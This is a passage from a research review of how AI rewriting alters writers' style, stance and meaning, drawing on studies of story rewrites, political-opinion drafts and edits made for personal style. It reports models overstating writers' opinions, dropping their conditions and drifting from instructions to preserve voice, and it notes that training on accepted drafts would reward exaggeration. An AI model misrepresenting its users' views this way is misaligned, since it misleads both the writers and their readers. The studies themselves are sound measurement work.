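Larger and newer models also change a writer's style, even when told to preserve it. For *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. The stories averaged 244 words and included Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Each model received every story with each of three instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it.

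Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the use of contractions. When told simply to improve the text, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67% and a standard measure of vocabulary diversity by 53%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to rewrite the text instead of improve it made little difference.

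The pronoun figure is far below the 40 to 60% that Abdulhai and colleagues found. The models and instructions differed, and it is also harder to avoid "I" when telling a story about one's own life than when arguing about self-driving cars.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. Most features still changed in the same direction as before, but 15% of the comparisons reversed. GPT and Claude, for example, now used slightly more contractions than the authors had. The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the", "of" and "to") by only 10 to 15%.

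Contrary to its purpose, the instruction made Claude's rewritten stories more alike in style than the plain instruction to improve did. Van Nuenen suggests that mentioning voice may lead the model to work on exactly those stylistic features, but the data can't confirm this.

Five more measures concern how the narrators explain and look back on events. The table gives the average change as Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

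| Feature | Improve | Improve and preserve voice |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" followed by an action verb | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Causal words such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Abstract nouns | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The drop in causal words is the change most relevant to opinions, since reasons are part of a position, and the voice instruction barely reduced that drop. But a text can give a reason without a causal word, as in "I left. The noise was unbearable." The count shows that models make reasoning less explicit, but someone would have to read the texts to find out whether the models removed any reasons.

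Some examples in Van Nuenen's paper suggest that the rewrites changed content, although Van Nuenen concludes that they changed form rather than content. A health insurance executive advised listeners that they shouldn't "just shut yourself off" to opportunities. Gemini, asked only to rewrite, produced "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown", which is stronger advice about something vaguer. Another narrator had checked on a stranger online out of a love of keeping people happy. Claude, instructed to preserve voice, changed this love to a "deep, almost instinctive need", which could easily give readers a different impression of the narrator.

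### Side effects of asking for one change

A person who dislikes a rewrite can ask for a specific change, but the model may then alter other things. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these side effects in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length, and asked models to change some of the scores and leave the rest alone.

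Let s be the list of scores of the original text, t the scores the request calls for, and r the scores of the model's rewrite. Chang and colleagues split the error t − r into a part that lies along the requested change t − s and a part at right angles to it. They then define

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested change) / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = (size of the error at right angles to it) / ‖r − s‖

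Miscalibration measures how much the model overdid or underdid what the person asked for. Orthogonality is the share of the model's changes that moved the text neither toward nor away from what the person asked for. Both are 0 for a perfect rewrite.

Suppose someone wants a draft's formality to fall by 0.4 with no change in reading difficulty. The model lowers both by 0.3. The drop in formality is 0.1 too small, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The total distance moved is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, and 0.3 of the movement was in difficulty, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71. At that value, the model has changed the text as much in a direction the person didn't request as in the one they did.

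Among the models Chang and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718 over 2,048 requests. Larger and newer models tended to be better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Some of these side effects were in attributes the model was asked to change. Each request named three of the four attributes, and changing those three in the wrong proportions also raised the score.

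Some attributes tended to change together. When a request asked only for harder text, Llama also made the text more formal. It did worse on requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder but less formal, than on requests that followed it. Llama behaved as if difficult text had to be formal, as it usually is in ordinary writing.

Telling a small Llama model not to change anything else did not solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped, so the model could produce better rewrites but rarely did. Chang and colleagues also trained the small model to hit its targets, using only difficulty and formality. Its average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its average orthogonality, which measures side effects, rose from 0.147 to 0.160. Part of the reason is that the untrained model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and unchanged texts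 have no side effects.

The models in this study are now old, and the four scores do not measure claims or conditions. Even so, the results make a series of edit requests harder to interpret. When a person asks for plainer words and then for more detail, the second request may be correcting a side effect of the first. In that case, an assistant that recorded it as a general preference for detail would be wrong.

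### Whether rewriting changes meaning

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) conclude that rewriting makes writing styles more uniform but retains a text's core content. They agree with Abdulhai and colleagues about style but not about meaning. Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says rewriting makes styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

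Sourati and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts, most of which have no rewritten version. They used these Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts to track variation in writing complexity from 2018 onwards, and found that the variation fell after the release of ChatGPT. The evidence on meaning comes from about 10,400 originals, which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote under instructions such as "polish" or "improve clarity".

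In the rewriting tests on Reddit stories and research abstracts, variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50% wherever the change was statistically significant. Programs trained to guess authors' traits from their writing were also less accurate on rewritten text, by six percentage points on average. Their errors were skewed in particular directions, and they more often mistook Republican members of Congress for Democrats, for example. Either the rewriting removed words that happen to be typical of Republicans, or it changed what the speakers said. Because the programs work from word patterns, their errors don't show which.

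For meaning, Sourati and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each original and its rewrite. If u and v are the two lists of numbers,

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction, and it was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. Four of the researchers also compared 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites. Their average rating was 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant that the information differed only in minor ways.

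Such a score can mislead. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of a sentence is just a count of its words. "The perks do not outweigh the cons" and "the cons do not outweigh the perks" contain the same words, so their similarity is 1 although one reverses the other. "The advantages are no greater than the drawbacks" means nearly the same as the first sentence, but they share only the word "the", and their similarity is 0.42. The score rises with shared wording even when the meaning is reversed. Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness because it is also based on word counts.

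Real embeddings do much better than this because they take account of word order and place "perks" near "advantages". But they still reduce a whole text to one point, whose position depends on topic, tone and vocabulary as well as on the claims. Reversing one comparison in a long essay may hardly move that point, while rewriting the essay in formal English may move it a lot, even if every claim stays the same.

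The score therefore can't settle the dispute. Neither a similarity above 0.95 nor a long arrow on a map by Abdulhai and colleagues shows whether a rewrite kept every condition. Van Nuenen found that stories whose style changed more also had somewhat lower similarity (a correlation of −0.26). Heavier rewriting may lose more meaning, the score may partly measure style, or both.

Van Nuenen and Abdulhai et al. both used the MiniLM embedding model for some of their results but came to opposite conclusions. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories, and took this as evidence that the content was intact. Abdulhai et al. found shifts of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 under the heavier instructions and concluded that the meaning had changed. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.85 corresponds to a distance of √(2 × (1 − 0.85)), or 0.55, and flattening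 the space to two dimensions can only shorten distances, so the two sets of numbers could easily reflect similar amounts of change.

How much a rewrite seems to change a text depends on the comparison. A rewrite looks almost identical to its original when compared with a random story, but it looks like a different essay when compared with a student's own cautious revision. Neither comparison shows whether the text still expresses what the writer thinks, which is what a person would want to know about their own text.

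Differences in measurement explain only part of the disagreement. Sourati and colleagues gave the models no advice about content, while in their main analysis Abdulhai and colleagues supplied comments that called for content changes. The texts also differed. A Reddit story about someone tied to a chair has events and images but no position to reverse, so the 20 pairs that the researchers read closely were a poor test of how rewriting affects opinions. The models that Sourati and colleagues used are also several generations old.

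The worked examples are stronger evidence here than the averages because anyone can check them by reading. They show that a model can keep a writer's subject and main claim while changing how strongly the writer holds it, under what conditions and why, but they don't show how common this is. To find out, researchers would have to list the claims, conditions and reasons in each original and look for each one in the rewrite, much as the French annotators did with citizens' contributions. A different test is to ask readers what they think the writer believes, as Röttger and colleagues did with AI-assisted paragraphs of political opinion.

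## Experiments in which people corrected AI drafts of their political opinions

Röttger and colleagues let writers correct AI drafts of their political opinions, then asked more than 10,000 readers for their impressions of the writers. These experiments are the most direct test of how much people correct such drafts and what they leave unchanged.

### The design of the main study

The main study took place in June and July 2025. The writers were 1,501 UK adults, a sample that matched the census on age, gender and race. Each writer dealt with three political propositions from a pool of 100, which covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and compulsory vaccination. For each proposition, the writer:

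1. rated their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning ambivalent;
2. listed at least two reasons as bullet points;
3. expanded the bullet points into a paragraph of at least 100 words;
4. received a paragraph that an AI model had written from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's own paragraph;
5. edited the AI paragraph until they felt that it reflected their opinion;
6. chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said that they liked both equally.

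The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used at the time. Every writer worked with each model once and with each type of input once. A model given only a rating or bullet points had to write 100 to 150 words. A model given the writer's paragraph had to "rewrite" or "improve" it without changing its length.

A separate group of 10,017 people then read the paragraphs and answered 29 questions about each one and its writer. About ten people rated each paragraph, without knowing who had written it or that AI might be involved. Röttger and colleagues use "distortion" for a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own text. To measure the distortion that remains after writers check the AI's text, their main comparison uses the AI paragraphs with all the writers' edits included and leaves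 out those that the writer liked less than their own.

The writers had an unusually good chance of catching errors because they had worked out their reasons and written them down before they saw the draft. Most people who ask for a draft do so to avoid that work, and have nothing of their own to compare it with.

### How much writers changed

The writers edited only 23% of the 4,503 drafts. The figure stayed below 30% for every model and every type of input, even when the model had seen only a number. The edits were also small. Their median similarity ratio was 0.96, which means a change of about 30 characters, or roughly five words, in a 125-word paragraph. Röttger and colleagues had planned to analyse edit distance, but because edits were much rarer and smaller than they expected, they instead analysed whether writers had edited at all.

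Writers could only correct the drafts by hand, so the 23% is a rate of direct edits. The same people might have made more corrections if they could also have asked a chat assistant for changes, since typing "less preachy" takes less effort than reworking a paragraph.

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases, preferred their own in 15.7%, and liked the two equally in 21.3%. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves.

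These figures imply that for at least 61% of the drafts, the writers made no edits and did not prefer their own paragraph. The 15.7% who did prefer their own text had just had the chance to edit the draft until it reflected their opinion. If any of them left the draft unedited, an assistant that recorded only edits would have counted a rejected draft as a success.

### How readers saw the writers

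When writers used AI, readers judged their political opinions to be 4 to 5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers also seemed about 7 points more confident and slightly less open to changing their minds. They came across as friendlier, more hopeful and less angry.

Readers also pictured people from more privileged groups. The odds that a reader placed the writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI, and the odds for income were 4.4 times as high. If half of readers had placed a writer above a certain level of education from the writer's own text, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise that share to 84%. The odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker rose by a factor of 4.1, and the odds that they took the writer to be White rose by a factor of 1.1.

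Readers also saw less difference between hesitant and assured writers, with the standard deviation of perceived confidence falling from 24.1 to 20.5 points. This smaller spread may matter as much as the shift in the average to someone trying to judge how strongly different people hold a view.

The size of the distortion depended on how much of the writer's own text the model had. The table shows the average size of the change, regardless of direction, across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100.

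| Input to the model | Average distortion (points) |
|---|---|
| Rating only | 10.2 |
| Bullet points | 9.8 |
| Own paragraph, "improve" | 5.9 |
| Own paragraph, "rewrite" | 4.5 |

Adding the reasons to the rating barely changed this average, while giving the model a full paragraph roughly halved it. Bullet points contain most of what a person thinks but little of how they would put it, such as where they hedge or what they dwell on. The choice of model mattered much less than whether it was given a full paragraph, as all three models averaged 8.3 to 8.4 points.

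The writers' edits can't have reduced these effects much, since they left more than three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Even if every edit had removed all the distortion from its draft, the average distortion would have fallen by less than a quarter. The results were similar when Röttger and colleagues used the drafts without the edits.

Two further studies tested how 800 of these paragraphs affected readers. In one, 802 readers decided how much of a 20p stake to entrust to each writer. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their own stance before and after reading.

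### What writers said they would accept

The main study also asked writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they were okay with AI changing particular aspects of how they came across. Their answers about the quality of their writing differed sharply from their answers about the content of their politics.

| Change | Average tolerance | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer writing | 80.8 | +9 |
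| More informative writing | 72.5 | +23 |
| More relevant writing | 71.7 | +8 |
| More extreme political stance | 35.0 | +4 to +5 |

Writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or demographic background, but they usually preferred the AI drafts, which changed all three. Across the 20 impressions on the 0-to-100 scale, the changes writers tolerated best also tended to be the largest (a correlation of 0.67). Röttger and colleagues think this pattern probably results from training on human ratings, because raters may like text that sounds informed, confident and upbeat.

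Writers' objections to exaggeration conflict with their approval of paragraphs that exaggerate a little, but they can be sincere in both. The tolerance questions were about AI assistance in general, while the choice was about one paragraph. An average shift of 4 or 5 points is clear over thousands of paragraphs but would be hard to see in any one of them.

### Warnings

Writers might have accepted the drafts because they didn't know that AI tends to exaggerate. To test this, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure in late 2025 with 669 new writers. Three of the four groups saw a pop-up warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. One warning described AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme and the writer less open to changing their views, both changes that writers disliked. Another described two changes that writers liked, and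 a third described all four.

No warning had a detectable effect. Writers without a warning edited 23.1% of drafts and strictly preferred the AI paragraph 57.8% of the time, and none of the other groups differed significantly. With about 160 writers and 480 drafts in each group, the margin of error on a difference in edit rates is at least 5 percentage points, so the warnings could have had a small effect on editing that went undetected, but they clearly didn't get most writers to edit.

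Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems right about ignorance of AI's general tendency to exaggerate, but a warning that AI "tends to" do this doesn't tell people which sentence exaggerates. Someone commenting on the Mill Road plans could take the warning seriously, look for something extreme, and find nothing wrong with "vital".

### Changing the draft instead of the writer

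In a third study, with another 769 writers, researchers tried to make the drafts more faithful before the writers saw them. They used only bullet points as input, because these had led to the largest increase in extremity in the main study. With no intervention, readers rated the writers 7.4 points more extreme based on their AI-assisted text than based on their own words.

One intervention added 113 words to the model's instructions, telling it that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 to 6.2 points, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The added instructions may have helped a little, but most of the exaggeration remained.

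The other intervention, reranking, had the model write several versions and picked one. Röttger and colleagues trained two programs on the ratings from the main study. One predicted the stance that readers would see in an AI paragraph, p. The other used the bullet points to predict the stance that readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph, t. Both stances are on the 0-to-100 scale. The difference in extremity is

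δ = |p − 50| − |t − 50|

and the chosen version is the one with the lowest penalty:

penalty = 0.688 × δ if δ is positive, or 0.448 × |δ| otherwise

The system penalizes exaggeration more than understatement because more writers had objected to exaggeration. Suppose readers would place the Mill Road resident's own paragraph at 65, a moderate degree of support for the cycle lane. A version at 80 is 15 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 10.3. A version at 72 is 7 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 4.8, while one at 57 is 8 points too mild and gets 3.6. The system picks the version at 57, which has the lowest penalty, although the one at 72 is slightly closer to the resident's view.

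The formula measures only the distance from the middle, so a version at 35, which opposes the lane, would have no penalty. This probably matters little in practice, since a model given a list of reasons for the lane will rarely argue against it. A more realistic concern is that two versions can have the same predicted stance even though only one includes the condition about the bus stop.

Reranking cut the average increase in extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. But its predictions for individual writers, based on their bullet points, were off by about 9 points on average, more than the distortion they were meant to correct. The chosen version could therefore still have been far off for any particular writer.

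Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph 48.8% of the time when drafts were reranked, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also shrank some of the changes that writers welcomed. The gain in apparent confidence fell by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in apparent knowledge by 16.7%. Across the paragraphs, readers tended to see writers with more extreme stances as more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), and reranking had larger side effects on the impressions that were more closely tied to extremity.

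Writers were less likely to choose the drafts that came closer to their own apparent stance, so an assistant trained on which drafts people accept would learn to exaggerate.

### Why a writer leaves a draft alone

The experiments leave at least four explanations for an unedited draft.

**The writer didn't notice the change.** Writers read a draft already knowing what they think. If a resident supports the cycle lane only if the bus stop stays, and the draft omits that condition, the resident may fill it in mentally and feel that the draft agrees with them. A councillor reading the same draft wouldn't know about the condition. The warnings did nothing to prevent this kind of mistake.

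Research on other writing tools also suggests that people miss a model's influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to favour one side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, found that writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. Being able to correct a draft seems to reassure people whether or not they do so. However, people in the study by Jakesch and colleagues got suggestions while they were still writing and may not have settled on a view, whereas the writers in the UK experiments had already written theirs down.

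**The writer accepted a trade-off.** They may have seen that the draft was a bit strong but thought the clarity was worth it. The reranking results fit this explanation, since drafts that were less strong and less clear were less popular. But a trade-off explains the choice between two paragraphs better than it explains the lack of editing, because a writer with a text box can delete "vital" and keep everything else. It explains the lack of editing only if the edit was too much effort, or if the strong wording was part of what made the text seem clear. By the stopping rule described earlier, if a person skips a five-second edit, it can't have mattered much to them.

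**The writer didn't care enough.** The participants were paid, and it didn't matter to them if a stranger thought they supported a policy more strongly than they did. Their median rating of the issues' importance was 65 out of 100, but many people who find an issue fairly important still wouldn't polish a paragraph about it for a survey. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may edit more when being misrepresented would have consequences for them. A lack of motivation would also explain why the warnings failed.

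Two findings suggest that low effort only partly explains why people accept AI text. AIhub reports that Jakesch and colleagues considered whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, and found that even those who took several minutes wrote heavily influenced statements. Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference where senior colleagues can see who wrote each review. They used 9,000 papers that each had one human-written review and one that a detection program classified as entirely AI-generated. The AI reviews gave higher scores, 4.43 on average against 4.13, and emphasised different strengths and weaknesses. So some people submit AI text under their own names even when their reputation is at stake. But the researchers selected reviews that looked wholly AI-generated, which excludes reviewers who corrected their drafts heavily, so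 the comparison can't show how often professionals edit. Reviewers who rely on AI might also score papers differently from other reviewers even without it.

**The writer rightly judged the draft a better statement of their view.** Many people hold firmer opinions than their prose suggests, and the writers' median confidence in their opinions was 74 out of 100. If a writer's own paragraph was muddled, readers may have underestimated their confidence, and a draft that made them seem more confident may have corrected that. The writers could compare the two texts, and they often said they preferred the draft because it stated their view better.

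Röttger and colleagues could check this because the writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them. With AI assistance, readers' impressions matched the writers' own answers less well. If the drafts had generally expressed people's views better, the match should have improved. This result is an average, so many individual drafts could still have been better than the writer's own text. But when a writer says "this reflects my opinion better", that isn't reliable evidence that readers will understand the opinion correctly.

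A writer may also have changed their mind. Reading a fluent case for their own side could strengthen their view a little. The draft would then match their opinion when they chose it, but not the one they had written down a few minutes earlier. Jakesch and colleagues found that an opinionated assistant affected what people thought as well as what they wrote.

These explanations probably all apply to some of the drafts. Failure to notice seems the most important for changes in strength and conditions, because it explains why people objected to changes they hadn't edited, without assuming that they knowingly accepted something they disliked. For the wording as a whole, a trade-off is more plausible, because people can see that the draft is smoother than their own writing. Neither explanation would justify an assistant in assuming that people endorse the sentences they leave unedited.

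### Why some drafts are too extreme and others too neutral

These paragraphs made their writers seem more extreme to readers, while heavy AI users in the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues produced more neutral essays. The most likely reason for the difference is the information the models received. In the UK experiments, the model always received the writer's view in some form and had to write a paragraph expressing it, whereas people in the essay study could ask for anything, including a balanced essay.

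Other research supports this explanation. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini produced more one-sided text when users requested writing help than when they made other kinds of request, because they had asked for one-sided text. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 issues in the Swedish election. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, but models nearly always wrote a negative text when asked for one.

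An instruction to take a side explains why a draft isn't neutral, but not why it goes further than the person did. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate call, the same model then classified the stance the argument expressed. With GPT-5.4, which is newer than the models in the UK experiments, only 14.7% of the arguments written to express "agree" were classified as "agree". Averaged over "agree" and "disagree", about 82% of the moderate arguments were classified as the strong version of the same stance, and almost none as neutral.

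Some of that exaggeration came from how GPT-5.4 read the arguments rather than how it wrote them. Nine people read 100 of the arguments, all about whether to abandon the use of AI. When GPT-5.4 had argued for "disagree", its second call consistently read the result as "disagree strongly", but most of the people did not. The check also found a worse fault in the writing. When GPT-5.4 was told to agree that AI should be abandoned, it wrote 20 arguments that most readers took as disagreeing. The percentages in *Stance Drift* are therefore a poor estimate of what human readers would see. But Röttger and colleagues found a shift in the same direction using human readers and older models, so misreading by the model doesn't explain all of the exaggeration.

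Newer models may also respond better to instructions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check its work as an impartial reviewer would and reason at medium effort before answering. The share of arguments that came back with the right stance rose from 59.3% to 77.5%, and most of the gain came with the added reasoning. The researchers changed both the writing and the reading steps, so the drafts may have improved by less. Still, the failure of the 113-word instruction with models from 2025 is weak evidence that instructions can't work now.

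Drafts made from bullet points were the most extreme, more so than drafts made from a bare rating, which suggests that models didn't exaggerate because they had too little information. The bullet points listed the writers' key reasons for their opinion, and people asked for reasons tend to leave out their doubts. The model therefore gets arguments for one side and no reservations. If this is right, including a line such as "I'm not sure about the cost" among the bullet points might reduce exaggeration more than an instruction not to exaggerate, but the experiments didn't test this.

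Models that know a person's view don't always shift it in the same direction, though. One student in the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues thought self-driving cars had great potential "but not right now", and worried about lost jobs and economic damage. Asked to expand the essay, Claude Haiku wrote of "catastrophic job losses" and of communities facing economic collapse. GPT-5 mini, given the same essay and instruction, agreed that widespread adoption was premature but recommended "a cautious, staged approach". The student might have told Claude to tone it down and GPT-5 mini to be firmer. Neither request would show whether the student generally likes strong or mild language, because in both cases the student would be asking for their original opinion back.

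## What people change in style, register and word choice

The writers in the UK experiments edited few drafts and changed little in them, so their corrections show almost nothing about wording. People change more when researchers ask them to make a draft sound like themselves, as Baumler and colleagues did with wedding vows, apologies, letters of condolence and five other kinds of personal text.

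### Making a draft sound like its sender

Each participant picked six of the eight tasks. They wrote two of them, chosen at random, without AI and edited drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini for the other four. They had to spend at least two minutes on a draft but could leave it unchanged. Baumler and colleagues analyzed 81 of the 100 people recruited, excluding anyone who did not finish the study or who never edited a draft. The results therefore describe people who were told to edit and were willing to do so, and don't measure how often people would correct such drafts unprompted.

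To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used LUAR, a model trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart, even when the topics differ. They measured the style similarity of two texts as the cosine similarity of their LUAR embeddings. As a check, they gave LUAR one unaided text and 81 candidates, only one of them by the same person. It ranked the right candidate first 45% of the time and among the top eight 83% of the time, against 1% and 10% for random guessing. LUAR evidently detects some individual style even in short texts, but it often matches a text to the wrong person.

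Editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own style. Similarity to their unaided writing rose by 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' g), and similarity to the model's writing fell by 0.41. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own (g = −1.43).

On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest possible importance, editing raised the text's similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to the model's writing from 0.73 to 0.69. This closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two scores. Two unaided texts by the same person would also score below 1, so 0.56 is closer to the realistic maximum than it looks.

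The edits moved each text further towards its editor's style than towards other participants' styles, so people did more than make the drafts sound generically human. But people left much the same features in place, and on average an edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to its editor's unaided writing.

Participants rated their edited texts as about as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01), and as more representative than the original drafts (g = 0.56). Individual ratings correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (0.24). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 people chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unchanged. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to originality than the others did, but no more weight to style.

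### Which words went and which stayed

Some edits removed well-known signs of AI writing. Participants took out 23% of the 254 em dashes and every instance of "dive" and "endeavor". The edited texts also had five times as many contractions as the drafts. When models rewrote people's stories, Van Nuenen found that a drop in contractions was one of the main changes.

Some participants made more personal edits, such as switching to British spelling or adding religious language to eulogies and letters of condolence. One took this language from a traditional Church of England eulogy. Another edit cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". But other participants added lines such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", which many editors would cut as a cliché. An assistant that assumed everyone wants plainer prose would serve these people badly. Participants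 also made the factual corrections mentioned earlier, although their task was to fix the style.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between LUAR's scores and the participants' ratings. Participants may have missed some of the model's habits, or LUAR may count features that people don't regard as part of their style.

The words that people kept support the first explanation. "Exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared 20 to 50 times in the model's text and at most once in the unaided texts, which contained about a third as many words. Each appeared roughly 15 to 30 times in the drafts that participants edited, and they removed each one only twice. Baumler and colleagues suggest that people look for well-known signs such as the em dash and overlook the rest. People may also miss the overuse because a single "understanding" looks normal in any one letter,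 and the pattern is visible only across dozens of drafts.

One participant's typing errors support the second explanation. This person added two sentences to a draft, typing "anotjer" for "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The additions raised the draft's similarity to the person's own writing from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the errors, the similarity fell to 0.70, so the errors accounted for more than two-fifths of the gain. The misspelling is probably not part of the person's style, but the missing spaces may be, since the same person left out the space after all six commas in their unaided texts.

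LUAR is also unreliable for small groups. Baumler and colleagues used it and a second style model to test whether the unedited drafts were further from the style of non-white participants who wanted their ethnicity to come across than from the style of white participants. The two models gave opposite results.

Each explanation probably holds for some features, so an assistant faces the same uncertainty about an unedited "understanding" as about the unedited "vital" in the Mill Road comment.

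Readers may notice things the writer didn't. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) sorted the reasons these users gave for judging whether a text was AI-generated. The users cited vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and formality in 12.3%. A friend who uses chatbots daily could well spot the words that Baumler's participants left in, and would also know how the sender normally writes. Baumler and colleagues did not test how readers react.

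### One apology before and after editing

One letter from the study shows how many kinds of correction an edit for style can involve. In it, someone apologises to a friend, Jennifer, for shouting at her in an Italian restaurant. Baumler and colleagues encouraged participants to make up the details. The letter, by an anonymous participant, is a single case that they present as relatively successful by their measures.

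| Draft | Corrected letter |
|---|---|
| "behavior", "realize" | "behaviour", "realise" |
| "I felt you dismissed my worries" | "I (wrongly) felt you dismissed my worries" |
| "instead of reacting impulsively" | "instead of reacting as I did" |
| "causing you pain" | "upsetting you" and "causing a bit of a scene", then "to put it mildly!" |
| "I hope we can move forward together" | "I really hope you will be there in the future" |

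The spelling is a matter of convention, but "(wrongly)" changes the apology. The draft described the feeling without judging it, and in the corrected letter the participant admits that the feeling was mistaken. Replacing "impulsively" may also change the content, since acting on impulse is a partial excuse, or the participant may just not use the word. "Upsetting you" is plainer and milder than "causing you pain", and the edit doesn't show which of these the participant wanted.

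The participant also changed "you've" to "you have", although participants as a group added contractions. An assistant that had learned from the group's edits would have added contractions to this letter, the opposite of what this participant wanted.

The editing worked by the researchers' measures. The word error rate between draft and letter was 0.32, similarity to the participant's own writing rose by 0.20, and the score from Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written, fell by 0.999 on a scale from 0 to 1.

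In a set of wedding vows that the researchers include as a less successful case, the participant changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" and replaced praise for the partner's "quick wit" with praise for his love. The word error rate was 0.093, the Pangram score did not change, and similarity to the participant's own writing fell slightly. If the partner isn't witty, the second change may be the most important correction in either text, but a measure of style does not reflect its importance.

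### What professional writers correct

Ordinary writers rarely explain their edits. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) reports a study that paid professional writers to label theirs. The researchers first had eight writers with creative writing degrees edit 200 AI paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words, then merged the 50 labels into seven categories. Next, 18 writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B and assigned a category to each of their 8,035 edits. About four-fifths of the paragraphs were literary fiction, and the rest were mostly travel and food writing.

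| Category | Share of edits | Draft | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | The sky "seemed to hover" | It "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | A man's laughter grows, "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | Short sentences, such as "He laughed more loudly" |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | An expressway is "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
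| Cliché | 17% | Being alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back" |
| Purple prose | 17% for these three together | Sobs rise from a "deep well of unspoken expectations" | "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | | A doctor's "fall from grace" begins with whispered concerns | A new opening about his gift for treating pain |
| Tense inconsistency | | Snowflakes "began to drift" down | They "drifted" |

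The shares were similar for all three models, which are now about two years old. Newer models may have different faults.

Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the same 50 paragraphs to three writers to see how far they agreed. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57, where 1 would be complete overlap. Even when they marked the same words, they sometimes disagreed about what was wrong and how to fix it. All three objected to "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, but one wrote that the numbers "stared back" and the other had them "barreling over one another". The third called it redundant and deleted it.

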